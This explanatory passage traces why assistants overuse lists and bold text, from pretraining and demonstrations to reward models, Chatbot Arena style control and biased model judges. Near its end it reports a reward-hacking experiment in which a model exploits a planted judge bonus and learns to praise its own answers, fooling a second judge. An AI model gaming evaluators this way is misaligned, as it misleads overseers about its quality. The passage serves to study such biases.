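The mean change is +373%, and three of the four tuned models had more than twice the average ratio of their base models. Mahapatra concludes that tuning has no effect because none of the changes is statistically significant, but a test that can't detect a thirteenfold increase is too weak to rule out an effect. A p-value of 0.26 means only that a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up about a quarter of the time if tuning did nothing.

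One rare feature can dominate these averages. Tuned OLMo's header ratio of about 2,097 accounts for more than four-fifths of its average. That ratio is high mostly because of the comparison text. For the OLMo models, Mahapatra used a sample of Dolma in which headers made up 0.000042% of tokens, or about one in 2.4 million. The tuned model wrote roughly one header per 1,100 tokens. Measured against the Pile, where headers are far more common, the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6.

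Llama 3.1 8B, the one pair with the opposite result, has a similar problem. About three-fifths of the base model's average comes from the phrase "delve into", so the pair provides little evidence about layout. The Mistral models aren't a true pair because the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2.

The prompts are also a problem, because a base model given a request for an essay may continue with more essay questions, and a numbered list of those would count as a list. Reporting headers and lists separately for each pair, using only answers that were essays, would be a much better test than averaging over 24 features.

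### The entropy remedy

Mahapatra also tried to prevent the excess during pretraining, by changing the loss so that it also rewards a model for staying uncertain:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda H(P_\theta)$$

Here L_CE is the ordinary loss, H is the entropy of the model's predictions, and λ sets the weight given to that entropy. Mahapatra trained four small models (410 million parameters each) with different values of λ.

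| λ | Average ratio | Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.70 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 786.5 |

Mahapatra recommends λ = 5, because the average ratio is closer to 1 than without the remedy and the text is the most varied. But perplexity rose from 48 to 787, meaning that on unseen text the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 787 equally likely options. Mahapatra takes this as a sign of diversity, but nearly random text would also contain very few repeated sequences. The study has no ratings of whether the output made sense.

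The remedy didn't reduce lists either. The ratio for numbered lists rose from 1.72 to 3.21, and the ratio for bullet points rose from 0.003 to 0.64. The average stayed near 1 because high and low ratios offset each other. By the study's own measure, λ = 0.1 came closest to human text, though it slightly raised perplexity. All four models were base models, so the experiment can't show whether assistant training matters.

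It does provide an unintended test of the argument from context. Given the same 15 requests for explanatory essays, the untreated model used numbered lists somewhat more often than the training text does, but it wrote no headers and almost no bullet points. If the request were enough to produce the whole familiar layout, headers and bullet points should have become more common too. However, the model was very small and may not have been able to identify what kind of text the prompts called for.

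### Layout before assistant training

A larger base model also produces formatting. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. The base model's essays contained a total of 28 Markdown features, such as headings and list items, and the tuned model's contained 5.

Freeburg argues that pretraining text creates the tendency towards this layout and that later training amplifies or suppresses it. Much of the well-organised text on the web comes from sites that use Markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, so a model would learn during pretraining that good explanations have headings and lists. Preference optimization could then select a layout the model had already learned.

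Ten essays from one pair of models are very thin evidence, and a good assistant might deliberately avoid lists in an essay. Still, the result shows that tuning doesn't always add formatting, since here it apparently removed some.

The age of the pretraining text may also matter. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, when the web already held a lot of chatbot writing. The phrase "delve into", which many readers associate with ChatGPT, was about 178 times as frequent in the Llama 3.1 base model's output as in the Pile, the highest ratio of any model in Mahapatra's study. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the small model trained only on the Pile never used the phrase. This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ greatly in size. But if recent base models have picked up an assistant's manner from the web, a layout that appears before SFT could still have originated in another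 developer's demonstrations.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | New demonstrations change the layout at SFT | Supported. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its use of lists, and many conventions became pronounced at SFT in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 |
| A common template | SFT makes different developers' models more alike in layout | Not supported by Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which acquired different conventions |
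| Preference optimization | Models gain lists and headers after SFT, even when the preferred answers have the same layouts as the demonstrations | Differences in form changed after SFT, but no one held the layout of the preferred answers constant |
| Pretraining text | Base models use the layout without seeing an example of it | Mixed. Llama 3.1 8B used some formatting, while a much smaller model used numbered lists but no headers and almost no bullet points |
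| The kind of question | People use as many lists as assistants when they answer the same questions | Not tested in these studies |

Several of these explanations can be true together. A base model may sometimes produce a layout, which demonstrations then make common and preference training makes nearly universal. To separate these effects, researchers could write two sets of demonstrations with the same facts, one in paragraphs and one in lists, and train a copy of the same base model on each. They would then give both copies the same preference training. If the copies still differed afterward, the demonstrations would have had a lasting effect. If both used lists, preference training would be the stronger influence.

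The prediction about people would be easier to test. OpenAssistant's volunteers and many assistants have already answered the same prompts, so researchers could count the lists in both sets of answers.

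## Human voters and reward models that favour lists and bold text

If 60% of a model's demonstrations contain lists, a model trained only to imitate them should use lists in about 60% of its answers at a temperature of 1. Preference optimization can push that figure much higher if the people or models comparing its answers favour lists. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this preference in people, GPT-4 and several reward models, then tested how it affects an assistant in training.

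### What people and GPT-4 chose

The 2025 revision of the paper counts how often lists and bold text appear in preferred and rejected answers. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 judged the answers in the other two collections, AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback.

| | Lists, preferred | Lists, rejected | Bold, preferred | Bold, rejected |
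|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 38.8% | 31.7% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | 61.7% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 34.5% | 27.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The seven-point gap for lists among human voters understates their preference, because pairs in which both answers have a list, or neither does, add nothing to the gap. If lists appeared in the two answers independently, the answer with a list would win about 58% of the pairs in which only one has a list. But models tend to agree on which prompts call for a list, so there are probably fewer of these pairs than independence implies, which would make the true share higher.

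But the lists themselves may not be why people preferred these answers. The preferred answers were also about 20% longer, and better models may use more lists.

Another problem with the AlpacaEval figures is that they partly reflect how GPT-4 lays out its own answers, as well as which answers it prefers. GPT-4 compared answers from 258 models with those of a GPT-4 model, so whenever a tested model lost, the preferred answer was GPT-4's.

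For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, which Zhang and colleagues suggest gave layout less influence on the result. The gap for bold text is indeed very small, but the gap for lists is nearly as large as in the human votes.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

To isolate the effect of layout, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from seven open models, selected those with a particular layout feature, and removed it to make a second version. They made 200 pairs for each feature and asked GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models to choose between the two versions. A judge unaffected by the feature should pick the original about half the time, with ties counted as half a win.

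| Preference model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% |

In the paper's detailed results, lists won 44.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons, tied 53% and lost 2.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives lists a win rate of 71%, slightly below the figure in the table. When GPT-4 Turbo didn't declare a tie, it almost always chose the list.

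Not every model favoured both lists and bold text. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, showed no preference for lists but did favour bold text. The remaining model, Zephyr, chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to remove several other biases, and the resulting model, OffsetBias, preferred lists more strongly than the original.

These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a feature, but not how strongly. Most reward models score answers so precisely that ties almost never occur, so a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a full win. The test also compares a list with the same text minus its markers, rather than with a well-written paragraph. No people judged these pairs, so the evidence about human taste comes only from the Chatbot Arena votes.

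Layout can also outweigh a difference in content. Two models correctly calculated that a 60-metre building casts a shadow of about 148.5 metres when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the answer with more rigorous notation, but switched its preference after Zhang and colleagues bolded key words in the other answer. They print two such reversals but don't report how common they are. In the other reversal, the reformatted answer also lacks a sentence from the original, so layout wasn't the only change.

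### A hundred pairs are enough

A reward model usually learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.2 gives 55%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favour a formatting feature. They took UltraFeedback answer pairs with a clear difference in quality, removed every pair that contained the feature, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which the answers differed only in that feature and the one with it was always marked as preferred.

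| Biased pairs added | Prefers lists | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | Not tested |

The full set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, which were enough to produce most of the increase in the preference for lists. This is probably because the answers in an added pair are otherwise identical, so the reward model can predict the winner only by giving the list a higher score. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways at once, so the model learns much less from it about any one difference.

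The test makes the bias unusually easy to learn, though. The researchers had removed all other lists from the data, so no pair showed a plain answer beating one with a list, as many pairs in real preference data do. The result shows that a reward model can learn the bias from few examples when none contradict it, but a hundred biased votes would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset.

Even without the added pairs, the reward model slightly favoured bold text, although its training comparisons contained none. It may have inherited this preference from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference optimization.

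### From a majority to a near-rule

Preference optimization tries to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from where it started. The usual objective, which Zhang and colleagues also give, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and D_KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting. For each prompt x, the model that maximises this expression gives an answer a the probability

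$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that answers with a list score higher than answers without one by a fixed gap Δ and are otherwise equal. The original probabilities of all the answers with lists then grow by the same factor relative to the rest, so

$$\text{new odds of a list} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If the model uses lists 60% of the time, the odds of a list are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.39, which raises the odds to about 11.1 and the share of lists to 11.1/12.1, or about 92%.

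In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that a judge picks a list over an otherwise equal answer 55% of the time. A judge with only a slight preference for lists can therefore produce a model that nearly always writes them.

| How often the judge picks the list | Reward gap | Lists, starting from 27% | Lists, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.05 | 38% | 71% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 50% | 80% |
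| 55% | 0.2 | 73% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 95% | 99% |

The formula multiplies each prompt's starting odds, so demonstrations still matter. If only 2% of a model's condolence messages contain a list, a gap of 0.2 raises that share to 13%, while the share for recipes rises from 60% to 92%. A reward model that also learned that lists don't suit condolences would give lists no bonus there, and the share would stay at 2%.

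### What happened after DPO and PPO

Actual training doesn't reach the formula's endpoint, but it does move in that direction. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through SFT only and used a reward model with both added biases, for lists and for bold text. They compared three methods:

- **Offline DPO:** The SFT model writes five answers to each prompt. The reward model picks the best and worst, and the model trains on all these pairs at once.
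- **Iterative DPO:** The same process runs in three rounds, each with new prompts and with answers from the latest version of the model.
- **PPO (proximal policy optimization):** A reinforcement learning algorithm keeps generating answers and adjusts the model according to their scores.

The table also includes two models that other teams trained from the same SFT model using their own reward models. The win rate is against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

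| Model | Answers with lists | Answers with bold | Win rate | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.0% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 48.7% | 41.5% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Another team's PPO | 57.4% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

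Lists became much more common under every method. Offline DPO raised their share from 27% to 45%, which by the formula implies a gap of only about 0.08 at the researchers' β of 0.1. PPO began with a β of 0.01, at which the same gap would have pushed lists almost to 100%, so its training must have stopped well short of the optimum.

Iterative DPO had a stronger effect than offline DPO. In each round, the researchers reset the starting point π₀ to the latest model, so the penalty applied only to drift within that round. Under the formula, if the gap stays the same, each of three rounds multiplies the odds by the same factor. The model also generated new answers in every round, so there were more lists for the reward model to select.

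Lists rose about as much in the other two teams' results, though neither team added biased pairs on purpose. Ordinary preference data can evidently have the same effect, so the planted bias may explain only part of the increase in the researchers' own models. The researchers didn't report matching runs from the SFT model with an unbiased reward model, which would have shown how much of the increase the planted bias caused.

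Win rates doubled or tripled, while scores on grade-school maths rose or fell by about five points at most. The answers may have become more helpful in ways that maths tests miss, but the contrast is at least consistent with better presentation. Neither increase brought lists close to universal use, so the results support a strong push towards one layout but not a fixed rule.

A reward model can also change the layout of answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several answers and the reward model chooses the one it scores highest. As the number of answers grew, the share of chosen answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4% with the most biased reward model, and it also rose with the reward model that had no added biases.

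To remove the bias, Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model to give separate scores for quality and layout, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the number of list items. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%. On a standard test of reward models, from which they had removed pairs that differed in lists or bold text, accuracy stayed about the same in three categories and rose from 85% to 89% in the fourth, reasoning. Deleting every training pair that contained a list or bold text instead removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

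### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes they win, so a popular layout can lift a model above a more accurate one. In August 2024 its organisers, a research group called LMSYS, tried to estimate this effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length, and the numbers of headers, list elements and bold phrases. In simplified notation, the probability that model A beats model B is

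$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here σ is the same function that turns a score difference into a probability, s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, and γ_k is the effect of feature k. For answers with f_A and f_B units of a feature, z_k is a normalised version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

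| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length was by far the strongest influence. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins 56% of the time. With the same difference in lists, it wins 50.8% of the time, or 52.8% if the regression leaves out length.

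Small effects can still reorder a ranking in which many models are close together.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth overall with both controls and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

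The organisers later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and kept style control. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the regression. Length still had a much larger coefficient (0.238) than headers (0.029), lists (0.020) or bold text (0.014). Emojis had almost no effect, but answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

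In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the web search ranking would default to the standard Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. Arena's *FAQ* still listed style control as part of the ranking method in 2026. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting several rankings for a bias towards the answer on the left and for an advantage that models have when the earlier turns of a conversation came from the same company. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival ranking based on users' preferences.

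### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers have a strong incentive to please Chatbot Arena's voters. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the Arena one of the most influential rankings of language models and writes that investors judge billions of dollars of spending partly by its scores.

In April 2025, Meta's entry in LMArena's ranking was a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned this entry, listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said that Meta had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the ranking, and changed its policies.

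The statement doesn't specify which habits Meta had trained into the model. LMArena reported later that month that controlling for style, tone and emojis lowered the experimental version's rank and raised that of the more neutral Claude 3.7. The model's manner evidently helped it win votes, but the published ranking doesn't separate the effect of lists and bold text from that of length and cheerfulness.

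Arena has since tightened its rules. From September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena marked its score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limited the ranking to models generally available to the public.

### The case that structure helps readers

People may vote for lists because lists help them. Someone with a sick basil plant can scan two bullet points and check the soil before reading about sunlight. Numbered steps let a cook find their place again after looking away, and a heading lets a reader skip what they already know. If so, preference optimization that teaches an assistant to use more lists improves the assistant, at least for questions like these.

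Votes alone can't establish this, because Chatbot Arena records which answer people chose but doesn't test whether they found the information faster, understood it better or remembered it. People can also misjudge content, as the crowd workers did when they rated ChatGPT's imitators so highly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

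A controlled reading test would randomly assign people to read the same facts in paragraphs or in a list, then time them and test their comprehension. Lists might well help people find one fact or follow a procedure, but they could be worse for explaining how several causes interact, because they leave out many of the connecting words that a paragraph needs. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown, but these would also have measured votes. In April 2025, LMArena still described its evidence as observational.

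Style control can't settle the question either, because its coefficient for lists combines every reason why lists win votes. Suppose that a list adds h to an answer's score by helping the reader and d by making the answer look thorough. The regression can estimate only the sum:

$$\gamma_{\text{list}} = h + d$$

If h is 0.1 and d is zero, lists are useful and voters are right to reward them, but if those values are swapped, lists are only decoration. The votes are the same in both cases, and so is the correction, which takes credit away from models that use lists. In the first case, the correction penalises models for writing answers that are easier to read.

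Length makes this harder still, because the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression controls for it. Long answers may win for other reasons and merely tend to contain lists, in which case 0.111 is too high. But if writing a list leads a model to cover more causes, some of the extra length is an effect of the list, and 0.031 is too low. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.031 in the earlier formula would raise the share of lists from 60% to 67% in training, and a gap of 0.111 would raise it to 82%.

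LMSYS gives a similar example in its list of limitations. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer and more accurate answers, so controlling for length could remove some of the credit for accuracy.

A single coefficient also averages over every kind of prompt. If lists added 0.20 for half of all prompts and subtracted 0.14 for the other half, the average would be 0.03, close to LMSYS's estimate, even though lists had a much larger effect in each half. Arena found different effects in web search, which suggests that the effects do vary by type of prompt.

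Experiments with matched pairs hold the facts constant, which a regression on votes can't do. But if people preferred the bulleted version of the same basil advice, the reason would still be unclear. One voter might have found the advice about drainage more quickly, while another might have taken the bold labels as a sign of expertise, and the site would count both votes the same way.

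## Model judges that mark layout above accuracy

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. Software puts the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and a set of criteria into a fixed prompt. The judge model writes an assessment that ends with a verdict in a standard form, which the software extracts.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test of this kind, uses 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure:

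1. A GPT-4 judge receives a question, the tested model's answer and an answer from an older GPT-4 model.
2. The judge writes its own answer to the question.
3. It looks for mistakes in the two answers and considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise.
4. It gives one of five verdicts, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better.
5. The software repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and a Bradley–Terry model turns all 1,000 verdicts into a score.

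The judge has no answer key, so it can catch an error only if it can work out the right answer itself.

### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues changed the prompt so that the judge compared the answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They set no weights for the criteria. They told the judge not to favour longer answers or answers that resembled its own. For style, they told it to look for varied, creative writing without "unnecessary or long lists, generic introductions, and pat summaries". This instruction treats the familiar pattern as a fault, whereas the scale ChatGPT used to grade LIMA's smaller experiments reserved its top mark for answers with headings or lists.

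They then measured how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Conciseness hardly mattered. Safety had a fairly high correlation, but most models had nearly identical safety scores, so it did little to separate them. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges weight the criteria in their own way and favour style and completeness.

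The correlation can't show that style decided the verdicts, because the judge gives all six ratings in one reply and may rate an answer's style highly when it favours the answer for other reasons. A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which suggests that judges barely distinguish them. The five criteria also left much of the variation in individual verdicts unexplained, from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for one version of DeepSeek R1. Once the researchers converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into Arena-Hard scores, the same criteria explained 100% of the variation. The scoring method may therefore account for much of the 0.999 figure.

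The judges also don't seem to have followed the style instruction. The highest-scoring model's sample answer, on building a chatbot to search files, has all three listed faults. It opens with "What a fantastic idea!", puts 24 list items under headings, and closes with a summary and "Good luck!". Yet this model must have had high style scores, because style and overall scores rose together.

In another test, the researchers altered every answer from this model in one way at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

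| Change | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A factual error lowered scores far less than sarcasm did, but the sarcasm was also a much larger change. In the printed example, the error reverses the advice in one of the 24 list items, while the sarcasm affects nearly every line. All the altered versions of that answer keep their headings and lists, so the drops in score probably reflect wording, length and tone more than layout.

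### Tests with known answers

As an alternative, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) from 19 existing tests. It has about 152,000 questions on knowledge, safety and following instructions, all with known correct answers. The knowledge questions cover areas including maths, coding and reasoning.

They used it to compare versions of Llama 3 8B trained on different data. In SFT, larger datasets and more varied prompts best predicted higher scores, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA. The researchers then applied DPO to three of the SFT models. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

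| SFT data | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by half or more, while knowledge scores fell slightly each time and the other changes were mostly small. GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the source of the preference data, and a GPT-4 model also judged Arena-Hard. DPO may therefore have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

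Some of the Arena-Hard gains could still be real improvements. Tests of knowledge don't measure how clear an explanation is. Arena-Hard's ranking of eight leading models also agreed fairly well with Chatbot Arena's human votes (a correlation of 0.81), though its correlations with two collections of tests that have known answers were only 0.51 and 0.40.

### The same content in Markdown and prose

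Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested layout directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers Markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means that the judge always chose Markdown. For 30 of the pairs, Soumik and a volunteer also chose the version they would rather read and use.

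| Judge | Bias, all questions | Bias, maths | Bias, creative writing | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown much more often than the two people did. The order of the answers had almost no effect, with a bias of at most 0.04 when both answers were identical. GPT-4o was close to the human average, but Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, strongly favoured lists and bold text. Formatting preferences can apparently differ between models from the same company.

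The human sample is very small. One person chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik's margin of error of about 13 percentage points treats the 60 choices as independent. The true margin is probably wider, because both people saw the same 30 pairs and two people can't represent readers in general. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far above either person's figure.

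The judges' preference was strongest for maths and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to use. The human results aren't broken down by subject, so some of the apparent bias on maths questions could be a preference that readers share.

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. Newer judges do well on a different test, of whether layout can make a wrong answer win. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 maths problems by pairing correct answers in plain text with wrong answers laid out with equations and step headings. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. Fake citations misled the judges more often. When wrong answers to factual questions cited invented studies, the same judges'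 accuracy was 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0%.

These results are consistent with Soumik's, because a judge can reliably reject a wrong sum and still prefer Markdown when both answers are right. This section's title is therefore too strong for current judges when correctness is easy to check. Layout probably matters most when answers are about equally good, which is common when developers compare several answers from one model.

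### Persuasive writing in research proposals

Judges also respond to rhetoric. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. A language model produced 15 variants of each idea. Some changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier, grander or more confident. Others removed the substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail, and a few changed both presentation and substance. In a sample of the style-only variants, annotators judged that about 93% kept the original scientific content.

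The benchmark has three measures:

- **Style Bias Index (SBI):** how far scores move when only the style changes.
- **Substance Recognition Rate (SRR):** how often a version with better content scores higher than one with worse content.
- **Adversarial Win Rate (AWR):** how often a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language.

The SBI formula uses a plain version as its reference and a paraphrase as a control, but the plain version cancels out:

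$$\operatorname{avg}\left|(J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\right| = \operatorname{avg}\left|J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{para}}\right|$$

Here J is the judge's score for each version. Because the formula averages absolute differences, random variation in a judge's scores also raises SBI. The average also covers five qualities, of which clarity scores changed the most. Clarity should depend partly on how someone writes, so not all of the measured change is bias.

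Ji and colleagues trained a small model, SciStyleExtractor, to correct the judges. It reads an idea and writes the judge a note that identifies the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing, and warns against rewarding it. The table averages results for four general-purpose judges, with and without background literature.

| Method | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
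| Judge told to consider style first | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from a large general model | 0.999 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from SciStyleExtractor | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

A tie counts as a failure, so an SRR of 50% isn't quite the same as guessing. Llama 3.1 8B had an SRR of only 2% in one setting, presumably because it gave most versions the same score.

SciStyleExtractor helped judges recognise good content much more than it reduced their sensitivity to style. A high AWR alone is weak evidence that a judge recognises good content, because a judge can also get one by marking down any ornate writing. The notes from the large general model seem to have made judges do this. AWR rose to 85%, but SRR barely improved and scores varied more with style than before.

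Small shifts in score can affect which ideas get funding or further work. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas by score, changing the style replaced an average of 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30.

### From the judge back to the model

A judge's preferences can pass to later models through training. Developers use judges to choose demonstrations and preferred answers, and a model trained on them may go on to write demonstrations or judge answers itself. If each judge favours lists, lists could become more common with each round of training. Researchers have tested some of the steps in this loop separately.

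| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judges favour Markdown when the content is the same | Tested, with differences between judges |
| Developers train models on judges' choices | Documented, for example with UltraFeedback |
| Training on a biased evaluator's choices makes lists more common | Tested by Zhang and colleagues with reward models |
| A formatting bonus in a model judge's score changes the trained model | Tested with a planted bonus, which worked on one of two datasets |
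| Students copy the layout of the models that write their demonstrations | Tested with ChatGPT's answers |
| The full loop makes assistants' layouts more uniform with each generation | Inferred |

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on a judge's scores and planted a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a particular feature. One feature was a specific output structure. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit the bonus after about 300 training steps. It scored 27.3 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after the same training without the bonus.

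On a medical dataset, the model never learned to use the structure. Wang and colleagues suggest that it appeared too rarely in the model's answers for training to reinforce it. The structure was also hard to produce, since Qwen3-4B managed it only 66% of the time when asked directly. Ordinary bulleted lists are easier and already common, so a model would probably discover a reward for them sooner.

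The same experiment shows that a second judge can fail to detect the damage. A model that learned to praise its own answers scored only 23.7 on the instruction test, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues think the habits their models learned may match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

No one has yet tracked how layout changes over several generations of judge and model. A test would need to start with a fixed base model and repeat the whole cycle, counting lists and headings each time. It would also need a second run in which the judge sees no formatting.

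### Correcting the judge

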